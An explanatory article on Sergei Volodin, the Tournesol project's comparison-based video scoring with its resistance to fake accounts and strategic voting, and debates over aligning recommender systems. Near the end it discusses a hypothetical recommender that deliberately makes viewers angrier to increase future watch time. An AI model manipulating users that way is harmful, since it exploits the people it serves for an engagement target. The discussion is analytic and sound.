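# Sergei Volodin on Tournesol and robustly beneficial recommender systems

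## Who Sergei Volodin is and what problem Tournesol addressed

Sergei Volodin is a software and machine-learning engineer who studied at EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland. He co-founded Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and judge which ones deserve a wide audience. The founders wanted recommendations to follow these judgments, not only what keeps people watching. Around the same time, Volodin also worked on the robustness of learned systems: neural networks that lose neurons, causal models that represent coincidences as causes, and game-playing agents that fail when an opponent behaves strangely.

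AI safety researchers ask how to make machines pursue what people actually want, often with machines in mind that do not exist yet. Tournesol's founders asked the same question about YouTube, and Volodin built much of the software they used to try to answer it.

### Career

Most public information about Volodin's career comes from a self-reported CV on the site of EPFL Alumni, the university's graduate network. Volodin's experience before Lausanne included a period at a high-frequency trading start-up, a small company that sold control systems for escape rooms, and a research internship at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology on an optimisation problem with uses in electricity grids.

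Volodin worked as a research assistant at EPFL from September 2017 to October 2019, spending the first year on an augmented-reality game that teaches children to add vectors. In the game, a ship has to reach its destination while wind and current push it off course. In the second year Volodin turned to the fault tolerance of neural networks. A neural network is a function made of many simple units, called neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the result on, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Volodin wanted to know how much the output changes when some neurons crash and send out zero.

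Volodin then interned at Google from November 2019 to February 2020. He worked on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. He tried to recover a map of what causes what in the agent's surroundings, and later continued the project as his master's thesis.

In June 2020 Volodin started two things. One was a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI mentored all eight of its interns virtually, according to its page *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020). The same page lists Volodin as working with a mentor called Adam on defences against adversarial policies, which are ways of playing that exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses. The mentor was almost certainly Adam Gleave, because CHAI's *Better adversarial defenses*, the software for Volodin's internship,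 includes code from an earlier project of Gleave's.

The other was Tournesol, where Volodin lists a role as co-founder and lead developer for the backend and machine learning from June 2020 to May 2021. Volodin received the master's degree in computer science in 2021 and was the first full-time engineer at a company called Fave from September 2021 to May 2022. The latest entry on the CV is a post as a machine-learning engineer at Sony's European semiconductor business. Its start and end dates are both May 2023, so it is unclear how long the job lasted.

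### What a recommender maximises

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos, to show each user. On YouTube, it fills the home page and suggests what to watch next. Before they helped launch Tournesol, the EPFL researchers Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician, and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a computer scientist, used YouTube as their main example of an AI system with power over people. In *Our forthcoming AI safety book*, they wrote that people watched over a billion hours of YouTube a day, or half an hour for each of its two billion users, and that 70% of the views came from recommendations.

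The 70% figure appears throughout this literature, but it is less certain than it looks. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, give it for 2019 but cite a 2018 source. *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs* traces it to YouTube's own estimate from 2017. Some writers apply it to views and others to hours. A recommendation also doesn't necessarily cause the view that follows it, because some viewers would have searched for the same video anyway. But even if the true share were half as large, the software would influence what people watch for hundreds of millions of hours a day.

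A recommender system that optimises for watch time predicts how long a user would watch each candidate video and favours the videos with the highest predictions, whether or not they are true. Suppose it predicts that a viewer has a one-in-five chance of clicking on a careful explanation of a vaccine and would then watch for five minutes. The expected watch time is one minute. If it predicts that the same viewer has a one-in-ten chance of clicking on a film about a cover-up and would then watch for thirty minutes, the expected watch time is three minutes, so it ranks the film higher.

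Watch time is a reasonable thing to measure because it is easy to collect and people tend to switch off what bores them. But people don't always value what they watch, and the gap can widen once a system pushes hard to increase watch time. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when somebody makes it a target, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang included the law in their book for that reason. They argued that the pursuit of attention had helped spread anti-vaccine material and hatred of minorities in Myanmar, and had therefore already caused deaths as a side effect.

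Others who shared the general worry were more careful about the evidence. Vendrov and Nixon, who argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that improving recommender systems was among the best causes a technically skilled person could take up, added a note in October 2021 conceding that the evidence tying concrete harms directly to these systems was weak and speculative. (The forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good. Jeremy Nixon was also one of Volodin's two co-authors at Google.)

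El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "align" to mean making such a system's objective reflect human values. An aligned video site would rank videos by something closer to what people would judge worth showing, and would give predicted watch time less weight or none. This leaves open whose judgment counts, and for which viewers. Vendrov and Nixon wrote of users' values, whereas Tournesol's default question asked volunteers whether a video should be *largely recommended*, which is a judgment about what other people ought to see. If a viewer is content to watch films alleging cover-ups every night, a recommender that supplies them serves that viewer's wishes well, but Tournesol's contributors might still vote the films down.

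El-Mhamdi and Hoang also distinguished preferences (what we want) from volitions (what we would want to want). Someone who keeps clicking on videos at two in the morning and regrets it at breakfast has a preference for watching the next video, but their volition is to stop. Watch time can measure only the preference. A volunteer who stops to compare two videos has a chance to express their volition, though they may not do so.

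### Why the founders began with the data

Hoang and colleagues began with the data rather than with a better ranking algorithm. They argued that today's large algorithms learn their behaviour from data, most of which comes from users. Anybody can be a user or pretend to be many users, and they noted that Facebook had to remove six billion fake accounts in a single year. Whoever controls enough of the data can therefore control the algorithm. From this they drew the rule that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted", which made the first job collecting a large and secure database of human judgments. Because they knew of no such database, they concluded that no learning algorithm could at present be safe.

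The last step of the argument is too strong because it treats safety as all or nothing. A spam filter that learns from uncontrolled mail makes mistakes but is still well worth having. It remains true that a better objective is of little use if strangers can forge the evidence of what people value, and that is enough to motivate the project. But the database changes nothing on YouTube unless YouTube, or somebody who can reach its viewers, uses it.

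Societies used to rely on what Hoang and colleagues call intermediate bodies, such as journalists, teachers and public health officials, to decide which messages to pass on or amplify. Platforms have taken over much of that work, and during the COVID-19 pandemic they often had to rule on health misinformation months before the World Health Organization did. Hoang and colleagues wanted Tournesol to return some of the work to such people, with an algorithm that could apply their judgments to billions of decisions a minute.

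An influential public database will attract people who want to manipulate it, so the team wanted the method that turns judgments into scores to have two properties.

Byzantine resilience means that a minority of participants who behave arbitrarily cannot change the result much. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan. Suppose five neighbours estimate the cost of a new roof for their shared garage. Four say 9,000, 10,000, 10,000 and 11,000 francs, and the fifth says a million. The average is 208,000, but the median, the middle figure when the estimates are sorted, is still 10,000. If three of the five gave absurdly high figures, the median would be absurdly high too. Hoang and colleagues accept the same limit for Tournesol, since no algorithm can protect against a malicious majority.

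Strategyproofness means that participants cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, which even people with no malicious intent may have reason to do. Suppose five flatmates want the heating at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees, and they agree to set it to the average, which is 20. The one who wants 21 can get it by claiming to want 26. If they use the median instead, the same exaggeration has no effect because the median is still 20, and claiming to want less than 20 would make the flat colder.

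Byzantine resilience and strategyproofness are different properties, though the median has both in these examples. If the flatmates drop the highest and lowest figures and average the other three, no single vandal can do much damage. But the flatmate who wants 21 still gains a little by claiming 30, because the lie moves the setting from 20 to about 20.3. Hoang and colleagues claimed Byzantine resilience for Tournesol's scoring model but only approximate strategyproofness.

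### "Robustly beneficial"

The Tournesol team's goal was a "robustly beneficial" algorithm, one that does good even when some of the data are wrong or hostile and its designers are unsure what is good. Hoang and El-Mhamdi popularised the phrase through a French book for general readers, *Le fabuleux chantier*, whose subtitle refers to making artificial intelligence "robustement bénéfique". EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* dates the launch to 28 November 2019. Hoang and El-Mhamdi first planned to call the book "AI kills", but dropped that title after readers of the Effective Altruism Forum objected. They had also said publicly that they worried the book might have side effects.

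"Robustly beneficial" soon became the name of a podcast, with an accompanying wiki, on which Lê, Mahdi and Louis discussed a research paper each week. An early episode covered an EPFL doctoral thesis on learning preferences from comparisons, the kind of data that Tournesol would later collect. In *The fabulous endeavor*, Hoang (2020) argued to a machine-learning conference that AI should be made robustly beneficial, again using YouTube's recommender as the example of an urgent case.

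Volodin is linked to the group through research and has no visible part in the book or the podcast. El-Mhamdi did a doctorate under Rachid Guerraoui in EPFL's Distributed Computing Laboratory, studying the robustness of biological networks and of machine learning spread over many computers. Volodin's second year as a research assistant was part of this line of work and led to *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019), with El-Mhamdi as a co-author. By the following summer, Volodin was building Tournesol with El-Mhamdi and Hoang. The two projects address similar problems, because a network with dead neurons and a poll with dishonest voters must both produce reliable output when some of their parts are bad and nobody knows which.

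### The written record

Volodin's writing on these subjects is small in volume and mostly joint. There are three papers, a long forum post and a forum answer.

Besides the fault-tolerance paper, Volodin co-wrote *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* at Google (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020). It proposed a way to make an agent test its own causal beliefs and appeared at a workshop of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Volodin is the first author and, on the CV, takes credit for all of the implementation and testing and 90% of the theory. The Tournesol paper has sixteen authors, with Hoang first, Volodin fourth and El-Mhamdi last, and Volodin's stated contribution to the text is part of the data analysis. Its opinions about platforms and society are those of the group and shouldn't be attributed to Volodin in particular.

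The forum post reports the CHAI internship. Volodin's CV lists the results as posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Adversarial Policies*, a set of slides by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues about their own earlier attack, cites "Volodin et al (2020)" for work on defending against adversarial policies. Together, these are good evidence of Volodin's authorship, although "et al" suggests that others contributed.

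In *How many EAs failed in high risk, high reward projects?*, mariushobbhahn (2022) asked the forum for examples of failure. A user called "sergia" replied the same day, 26 April, with a short, unhappy account of work on aligning recommender systems. The reply mentions an association that sergia had helped to launch as its only developer, internships at CHAI and Google, and a degree from a European university. The attribution to Volodin rests on these details because the reply is unsigned, but they all fit him, and it is hard to think of anyone else they would fit.

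Searches for Volodin's name and for "sergia" found no personal blog and no posts on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk is a common topic. LessWrong does have a post by someone else, *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, which discusses Hoang's belief that Tournesol matters for alignment. The forum answer is the only source for Volodin's own verdict on Tournesol.

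## How Tournesol turned comparisons into video scores

Tournesol's founders distrusted any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, so they had to control who could contribute and how much influence one person's opinion could have. According to Hoang and colleagues, as of May 2021 contributors compared two videos at a time, and the system used these comparisons to produce an individual score for each contributor's opinion of a video and a global score for all contributors together.

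### From the slider to the database

A contributor chose two videos and moved a slider between 0, which meant that the left video was far better, and 100, which meant that the right one was. A position of 50 meant that they deserved similar scores. Contributors could do this for ten criteria, but the site showed only "should be largely recommended" by default, to avoid overwhelming newcomers. Four of the optional criteria concerned what a viewer would learn: whether the video was reliable, clear, accessible to lay people and about something important enough to act on. The other five covered whether it provoked thought, entertained, encouraged better habits, appealed to minority groups, and was unlikely to be misunderstood if recommended widely. Hoang and colleagues expected most contributors to rely on the names of the criteria rather than read the longer descriptions on the project's wiki.

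Tournesol asked contributors to compare videos rather than mark them on a fixed scale because people use such scales differently. If only very rigorous people review a mathematics video, it may get a lower mark for reliability than a sloppier video with lenient reviewers. A strict contributor who compares two videos is strict about both. But contributors made their comparisons with a slider, which brought back some of the problem. One contributor stayed close to the middle while another, who had rated similar videos, gave more extreme ratings, so their individual scores could differ even where their opinions did not.

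Contributors could also rate their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 3, where 0 had the same effect as skipping the criterion. The team wrote that the program used these ratings, but the published formula has no term for them. Anyone who feared social or political pressure could keep a judgment private, and it would still affect the global scores.

Only verified contributors counted towards those global scores, though unverified contributors still received individual scores. Tournesol verified people through email addresses at domains its team had picked by hand, such as those of EPFL and the World Health Organization, because fake accounts seemed hard to create there in bulk. The list excluded Gmail. It also excluded personal domains, because their owners, or anyone who hacked them, could create as many addresses as they liked. Hoang and colleagues conceded that this system did not rule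 out fake accounts and that it excluded most potential contributors. They were working on a way for people to vouch for one another.

### The formula

The program looked for the scores that made a single number, the loss, as small as possible, and it treated each criterion separately. It first converted the slider's position into a rating, r = (slider − 50)/50, which runs from −1 to 1. The loss was

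Loss = Σ ln(1 + e^(r·t)) + λ Σ w·|θ − ρ| + νλ Σ ρ²

Here θ is an individual score and ρ is a global score. The first sum runs over all comparisons, and t is the contributor's score for the first video minus their score for the second. The second sum runs over every verified contributor and every video, with w as the contributor's weight on that video. The third runs over the videos. The settings λ and ν were both 1 on the live site.

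According to the paper, r = 1 means the first video is better, but the formula works only if a positive rating favours the second. That reading also fits the slider if the left video is the first.

The first term comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard 1952 method for inferring scores from contests. In this model, the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely the contributor is to prefer the higher-scoring video. If the second video is one point ahead, the contributor is e (about 2.7) times as likely to prefer it as the first, which gives it a 73% chance of being chosen. Choosing the second video then adds 0.31 to the loss, while choosing the first adds 1.31. The program can reduce the loss by adjusting the scores to make the contributor's actual choices more probable.

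Bradley and Terry designed their model only for wins and losses, but a slider also allows answers in between. When the slider is in the middle, r is 0 and the term equals ln 2 whatever the scores are, so the comparison has no effect on the scores. Hoang and colleagues admitted that this is a flaw, because a contributor's answer that two videos are equally good should bring their scores closer together.

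The formula has a similar flaw with mild preferences. Suppose the second video is already five points ahead and a contributor puts the slider at 55. This would naturally mean that the gap is too large, but the formula still pushes the scores slightly further apart. A middle rating can also do some harm, because it counts towards the number of ratings that sets the contributor's weight, at least as the paper defines that number. It can therefore increase the influence of an opinion it did nothing to inform.

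The second term ties each individual score to the global score. It uses the distance between them, not the square of the distance, so a contributor pulls on the global score with the same force whether they are one point away or a thousand. That force is proportional to the weight w = R/(3 + R), where R is the number of times the contributor has rated the video. The weight is 0.25 after one rating, 0.5 after three and 0.75 after nine, and it never exceeds 1. Hoang and colleagues call this principle "one voter, one unit force". The limit applies to each video separately, so somebody who compares hundreds of videos can have nearly full force on all of them. A few contributors supplied most of the ratings.

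The tie works in both directions, and it can keep a newcomer's scores equal to the global ones. If an unverified contributor has made only one comparison, between two videos with equal global scores, the tie resists any movement of either individual score with a force of 0.25. The comparison pushes the two scores apart with a force of half the rating, which exceeds 0.25 only if the slider is above 75 or below 25. At 70, for example, both individual scores stay equal to the global ones.

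The third term penalises global scores for being far from zero. It matters most when few people have rated a video.

### A worked example

Hold the individual scores fixed and consider the global score of one video. Contributors whose individual scores lie above it pull it up, each with a force equal to their weight, and those below pull it down. With ν at 1, the squared term pulls it towards zero with a force of twice the score. The global score settles where

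2ρ = total weight above − total weight below

(Anyone whose individual score equals ρ exactly can supply whatever pull the balance needs, up to their weight, in either direction.)

The right-hand side can't exceed the total weight of everyone who rated the video, so the global score can't exceed half that total. One contributor with nine ratings has a weight of 0.75 and can raise the score to at most 0.375, however high their individual score is. Eight such contributors have a total weight of 6 and can raise it to at most 3. If all eight have an individual score of 2, the global score is 2, because no individual score is higher. The limit also holds when the program adjusts the individual scores at the same time, since the global score must still satisfy the same balance.

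Suppose the eight contributors disagree, with individual scores of 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2 and 2.5. The median is 1.5, but the squared term holds the global score down to 1. With ten times as many contributors at each score, eighty in all, the median is still 1.5 and the global score rises to match it. The contributors' combined pull is ten times stronger, while the pull towards zero at any given score is unchanged. With many contributors, the weight above the global score must therefore nearly equal the weight below it, which makes the score a weighted median.

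If one of the eighty contributors raised their individual score from 2.5 to 1,000, the average would rise from 1.5 to about 14. The global score would not change, because that contributor's score was already above it and their influence does not grow with distance from it.

### How much protection this gave

In his CV at EPFL Alumni, Volodin calls the algorithms "byzantine-proof" and resilient to attacks by under 51% of participants. That is roughly right for attacks that try to push a score outside the range of honest scores, but a smaller minority can still move the score within that range. In the example with eighty contributors, suppose attackers add verified accounts, each with nine ratings and an absurdly high score for the video. If the honest scores stay fixed, the attackers need 87 accounts, or 52% of the new total, to push the global score above 2.5, the highest honest score. Thirty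 accounts, or 27%, are enough to move it from 1.5 to 2.

The 51% also refers to the weight on a particular video. If three people have rated an obscure video, two of them are a majority, so the median offers no protection. The remaining protection is the squared term, which keeps two contributors from raising the score above 1.

The paper makes more cautious claims than the CV, especially about people who misreport their preferences to get their way. The team based its method on Licchavi, a framework described in *Strategyproof Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2021) and named after a clan in ancient India with an early form of democracy. *Strategyproof Learning* considers a single contributor who knows everyone else's data and wants the global scores to be as close as possible to their own preferences. Under certain conditions, once this person has answered enough questions,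 lying can't bring the scores appreciably closer to their preferences than honest answers would. Licchavi gives no such general guarantee without those conditions.

Hoang and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem "does not quite apply" to Tournesol, for two reasons. The less important is that the comparison term does not meet a condition called gradient-PAC, which roughly means that enough honest answers reliably lead the program to the contributor's true preferences. The trouble with middle and mild ratings suggests why it might not. The more important reason is that the theorem requires each question to concern one score, but every comparison concerns two. The team had chosen comparisons to get better judgments, but this left it without a proof that people would have no reason to fake them.

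Full strategyproofness was not a realistic standard. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite a result from the 1970s that dictatorship is the only deterministic voting rule that is strategyproof and respects unanimous wishes. But Tournesol limited each person's influence, so people had less to gain from lying than they would with an average. Nobody had shown how much less, and Hoang and colleagues left that to future research.

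### Volodin's share

Volodin's CV lists work on Tournesol's machine learning and its backend, which stores judgments and serves scores. It also lists system administration and parts of the user-facing site, the algorithm's design and the data analysis. It does not list the loss function among Volodin's contributions.

The design work was on "online updates via Golden Ratio Search", which means updating scores as new data come in. Golden ratio search finds the lowest point of a curve with a single dip. It compares the curve's height at two points in an interval, discards the end that can't contain the lowest point, and repeats this on the remaining 62%. Ten rounds reduce the interval to less than 1% of its original length. The method suits a program that adjusts one score while holding the others fixed, though neither the CV nor the paper explains exactly how Tournesol used it.

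For the data analysis, Volodin charted how the ranking of videos changes with λ and ν. The ranking was sensitive to both, which Hoang and colleagues attributed to the very uneven numbers of ratings that videos had received. In the worked example, the video that eighty people rated has a median of 1.5, while a single enthusiast with nine ratings scored another video at 3. With ν at 1, the enthusiast's video gets 0.375 and ranks far below the other. With ν at 0.1, the ceiling rises to 3.75, so the enthusiast's video gets its full 3 and ranks first. ν therefore affects how many people must like a video before the site promotes it. The team planned to lower ν as more contributors joined, and pointed out that neither λ nor ν would matter much once there were many very active contributors.

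### What Solidago changed

Volodin did not co-write the later papers on the method. The team later replaced the single formula with Solidago, a chain of separate steps. Tournesol's *Pipeline*, the software's documentation, lists the current default settings for these steps.

Solidago computes individual scores from each person's own comparisons, without tying them to the global scores, and it corrects how a slider left in the middle is handled. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2024, in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, that under their model a new comparison changes the scores according to whether the rating is above or below the one expected from the current gap. In Solidago's version, all slider positions are equally likely when two videos are equally good. If the second video is three points ahead, the expected rating is about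 0.67, which corresponds to a slider position of 84. A contributor who sets the slider at 50 or 70 therefore narrows the gap. The 2021 formula would have ignored the 50 and widened the gap in response to the 70.

This model gives a score of zero to any video that the contributor has never compared. In *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) proposed letting such a video inherit a score from its channel. Predictions of this kind can lower a video's score because it won a comparison. Suppose a model scores videos by a single feature, of which video A has one unit and video B has two. When somebody prefers A to B, the model treats the feature as a defect and lowers A's score as well as B's. Fageot and colleagues proved that the channel method never lowers a video's score for winning a comparison, and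 in simulations the method helped most when data were scarce.

The team has also softened its objection to direct ratings. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) note that one click is enough to mark a video that denies climate change as harmful, while a comparison is better for choosing between two good explanations of climate change. In their simulations, contributors with a fixed amount of effort did best by combining ratings and comparisons when the order of the top videos mattered most and the software chose which top videos to compare. Solidago uses neither this method nor the channel method by default.

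Other steps deal with weaknesses that Hoang and colleagues had listed in 2021. Trust now spreads from verified accounts to the people they vouch for. Accounts with little trust also get some voting rights, up to a limit that depends on how much trusted support a video has. Private judgments count for half as much as public ones. A scaling step stretches and shifts each person's scores to fit those of other contributors, so that two people can agree even if one stays near the middle of the slider and the other goes to the ends.

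The last big change is that Tournesol now sets the global score by default near the 20th percentile instead of the median. This is the point with a fifth of the voting weight below it and four fifths above. Tournesol still pulls the score towards zero when votes are few. Ignoring that pull, the eighty contributors' video would drop from 1.5 to 1. A video that most people love and a quarter detest now scores badly, which favours videos that nearly everyone finds acceptable. An attacker now needs more than 80% of the voting weight on a video to push its score above every honest opinion, but only a little over 20% to drag it below them all.

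## What came of Tournesol and whether recommender systems are an alignment problem

### What Tournesol collected

According to Volodin's CV at EPFL Alumni, Tournesol gathered about 50,000 pairwise comparisons from roughly 2,000 people, 500 of them affiliated with research institutions. These figures are presumably from May 2021, when the job ended. It is unclear whether judging one pair of videos on ten criteria counts as one comparison or ten.

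Even on the generous reading, the database was small compared with YouTube, where people upload 500 hours of video every minute. Each comparison rates two videos, so 50,000 comparisons make 100,000 ratings. Spread evenly, that would have been enough to give about 1,400 videos eight contributors with nine ratings each, like the video in the worked example.

The coverage was very uneven because a few contributors supplied most of the ratings. If the 500 researchers were roughly the people Tournesol could verify, three-quarters of the contributors had no influence on the global scores.

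Hoang and colleagues drew a graph that linked any two videos somebody had compared. It had a dense centre, but many videos had few links to the rest, which makes it hard to put all the videos on one scale. Contributors also seemed to rate mostly videos they already thought worth recommending, so the database probably contained few of the videos that the founders most wanted YouTube to stop promoting.

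In VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, from around March 2022, Hoang still called the lack of data "by far" the main limitation. By then Tournesol offered recommendations in English, French and German, and two technology companies, PolyConseil and Kleis, had contributed code. Hoang expected that persuading large companies to use the scores would be "a huge challenge", and he first wanted to show that the scores were good at identifying top content.

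Tournesol reached viewers through a browser extension that puts its recommendations on YouTube's home page. Tournesol updated the Firefox version on 7 May 2026, five years after Volodin left, and was still appealing for a very large panel of citizens. The extension had an average rating of 4.9 out of 5, but from only 45 people. The project is clearly still active, but the extension changes YouTube only for people who install it.

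### Volodin's account of the failure

In the 2022 reply to mariushobbhahn, Volodin reported having "failed to do any meaningful work on recommender systems alignment", but still treated the problem as important. Volodin's CV gives a more positive account, listing a working search engine for videos and noting that the project "is with a bigger team now". The two accounts are compatible if "meaningful" means changing what YouTube recommends.

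Volodin wrote that YouTube had privately acknowledged a problem with disinformation, including COVID disinformation from Russia, but had said it would do nothing, with or without Tournesol's help. This is one person's recollection, with no date and nobody at YouTube named, and what an employee says in a private meeting may not be company policy. The claim also can't be true of YouTube's conduct in general, because VentureBeat describes Google, YouTube's owner, responding to complaints about the algorithm by changing policies and purging accounts that broke its rules. Volodin may have meant that YouTube refused to change how it ranked videos, a narrower and more believable claim.

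Volodin also recalled being the "single developer", which is not literally true. In the CV, Volodin claims only parts of the user-facing site and of the algorithm's design, and Hoang and colleagues thanked many volunteers for contributing code. Hoang told VentureBeat that a few friends had built the platform over a year in their spare time. But Volodin was complaining about a real shortage of programmers. In early 2021 Hoang thought the most important way to help was to find more of them, and according to the paper that summer, the association was looking for money to hire some. Volodin may well have been the only person working steadily on the software.

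There is also an allegation that employers silenced colleagues' papers on the subject, but no papers or employers are named. Tournesol's other founders may not have shared Volodin's verdict, and Hoang evidently didn't, since the project continued.

### Evidence of harm

Whether the effort was worth making depends on how much harm recommender systems do, or how much good they could do. In May 2019, Vendrov and Nixon estimated in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, equivalent to 100 million people using them around the clock. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would be a million quality-adjusted life years (years in full health, or the equivalent) every year. The 1% is a guess, and Vendrov expressed "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

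Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, wasn't convinced that there was a major problem. Vendrov and Nixon had cited four sources for the harm. Two were news articles, which Shah didn't trust. Another, cited as evidence of damaged relationships, studied what users believed about Facebook's algorithm and had no visible connection to that harm. The last concerned phones and mental capacity, and Shah asked why recommender systems should be blamed when email could just as easily be the cause. Vendrov agreed, and this exchange led to the concession of October 2021.

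Shah objected that somebody who can't identify a problem also can't tell whether a change will make things better or worse, and that scale magnifies mistakes as much as improvements. This was not a claim that recommender systems are harmless. Vendrov replied that some changes, such as optimising for what users would endorse on reflection, would be good in most circumstances, whether or not recommender systems were doing harm.

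Shah replied that this could go wrong in several ways. A company might train a system on a few thousand reflective judgments, and the system might then give a high score to something terrible that was unlike anything in the data. The people who supplied the judgments might differ from other users, so users who wanted mindless fun could no longer find it. Or people might be bad at making such judgments, reject everything that seemed unvirtuous, and then stop using the service because it had become dull.

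The worry about unrepresentative judges applies to Tournesol. A quarter of its contributors had ties to research institutions, and Hoang and colleagues expected young, male, technically minded people to be overrepresented. They were considering extra voting rights for underrepresented groups and, on topics such as vaccines, for experts. Extra votes might make the sample more balanced, but the scores would then also depend on who decides which groups count and who is an expert.

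In a later forum post, written with comments from Hoang, the author argues again that recommender systems cause harm and gives more examples. Besides Myanmar, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already cited, these include a worldwide decline in democracy since about 2012 and studies that link heavy social media use with polarisation. Another is "mute news", important information that hardly anybody sees, such as a major climate report that came out at the same time as the footballer Lionel Messi's move to Paris and got little attention. The author concedes that direct causation is hard to establish for the decline in democracy, so the post doesn't answer Shah. Many other things changed around 2012, and newspapers would have covered Messi without an algorithm.

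### What carries over to other AI systems

Vendrov and Nixon argued mainly that work on recommender systems would help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Direct harm was a lesser part of their case. Both kinds of system have to learn what people value from limited feedback, explain their decisions, and withstand manipulation. Recommender systems already face attacks from intelligence agencies and companies trying to promote their websites, so researchers can find out quickly whether a defence works. Tournesol's interest in fake accounts and dishonest votes fits this argument well.

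They guessed that solving the problem for recommender systems would solve 1 to 10% of the problem for AGI, and that this would reduce the risk from AI by 0.01 to 0.1%. They put that risk at 3 billion quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year, so the indirect benefit would be 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year, about the same as their estimate of the direct benefit.

They also saw ways the work could backfire. A company that can reduce the anger in a feed can also increase it. A system that suppresses anger may suppress justified anger at a genocide. If recommender systems came to seem trustworthy, people might also trust more powerful systems on which the same techniques didn't work.

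Shah replied to the argument from shared problems that anyone who cares mainly about AGI should work on AGI. This seems sound as a rule for choosing a career, though it has less force for someone who also cares about the direct benefit, or who can test a defence only on a real platform. Shah added that an AGI would deliberately make plans in new situations, whereas recommender systems do not. Vendrov regarded this as the main point of disagreement, and pointed out that companies were training a small but growing share of recommender systems by reinforcement learning, which can produce new sequences of actions aimed at a goal. Shah thought that most such systems just repeated what had worked before.

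The distinction matters for polarisation. A recommender might promote an angry political video simply because it predicts that viewers who click on it will watch several more that evening. Making viewers angrier this month so that they watch more next month would take something closer to a plan. In the discussion under *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, one reader noted that a system trained only to predict past data gains nothing by changing its viewers, because it can't affect the past. The post's author agreed that the danger comes mostly from training that resembles reinforcement learning, and couldn't say whether YouTube used it, but cited a paper that had tried such a method there.

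Hoang went further and thought it likely that YouTube's algorithm would reach AGI within about ten years. The post, from early 2021, gives three reasons: YouTube profits from better recommendations, it has an enormous amount of video to learn from, and Google can pay for very large models. The author thought this less likely than Hoang did but no longer found it ridiculous.

One commenter objected that it would cost too much. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost about 6 cents per thousand tokens, which are pieces of text roughly the size of a short word. A model powerful enough to be dangerous might cost a thousand times as much, or 6 cents per token, while a YouTuber earned 1 to 3 cents per ad view. The author answered that YouTube's revenue mattered, not the YouTubers'. The commenter then estimated that making the model a hundred times larger would pay only if revenue rose about thirtyfold.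 That seemed absurd to the commenter, who became less sure after remembering how much better GPT-3 was than its predecessor, which was a hundred times smaller.

The same commenter also objected that YouTube wasn't trying to build an AGI, so a company that was trying would build one first. This simpler objection has held up better, since the most capable systems of 2026 are general-purpose models from companies that set out to build them. Google is one of these companies and could use such a model to recommend videos, but the risk would then come from the model, not from anything specific to YouTube.

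The post's other argument, which doesn't depend on YouTube, is that researchers who want machines to learn human values need data on what people value. Tournesol's data would include the errors and attacks that occur in real life, and researchers could use it to compare methods or to test assumptions about how many contributors are dishonest. Tournesol also recorded how long contributors took and how they moved the slider, in the hope of telling considered judgments from hasty ones. Alignment research is a sensible use for a modest database, but the data would teach a machine only about the narrow question of which videos deserve an audience. Hoang and colleagues admitted that it was unclear how best to use the data for alignment.

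### How anyone would measure alignment

TedSanders, a user who worked on Netflix's recommender system, replied to Vendrov and Nixon's question of why such systems weren't already aligned, "I genuinely don't know what this means." He argued that people surely preferred Netflix's recommendations to random ones, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense. Without a way to measure anything more, he said, nobody could tell whether they were making progress.

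Another user, who had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time, disputed even the basic sense. This suggests that, at a minimum, users should be better off with the recommender than without it. Others proposed surveying people on whether a service improves their lives and comparing the answers with how much they let the next video play automatically.

Sanders saw a problem with relying on what people say they want, because they ask for uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If Netflix gave them the documentaries and more of them cancelled, it would be hard to say which choice reflected what they really wanted. Sanders also argued that Netflix had an incentive to get this right, because it earns money from subscriptions, not hours watched. That argument is weaker for YouTube, which earns more from advertising when people watch more.

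One answer to Sanders is to use Tournesol's scores. Anybody could look up the global scores of the videos YouTube recommends and check whether the average rises over time. Although the result would measure agreement with Tournesol's contributors, and only on videos they had compared, it would still be more than Vendrov and Nixon had to offer in 2019.

Vendrov believed that the main thing missing was a good measure of user value, and that most companies would start optimising for a well-tested one even if that somewhat slowed their short-term growth. Volodin's recollection, if accurate, counts against this, because YouTube agreed that there was a problem and still declined to act. But Tournesol had no well-tested measure to offer, so the theory hasn't really been tested.

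### Changing recommendations in practice

Outsiders can now change a feed and observe the effect without the platform's help. In November 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* on an experiment with about 1,250 users of X, formerly Twitter, who agreed to install a browser extension. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, the extension moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had roughly the opposite effect. This is better evidence that ranking affects attitudes than Vendrov and Nixon had. The effect is small, though, and the experiment doesn't establish how much of the existing hostility X's own algorithm caused.

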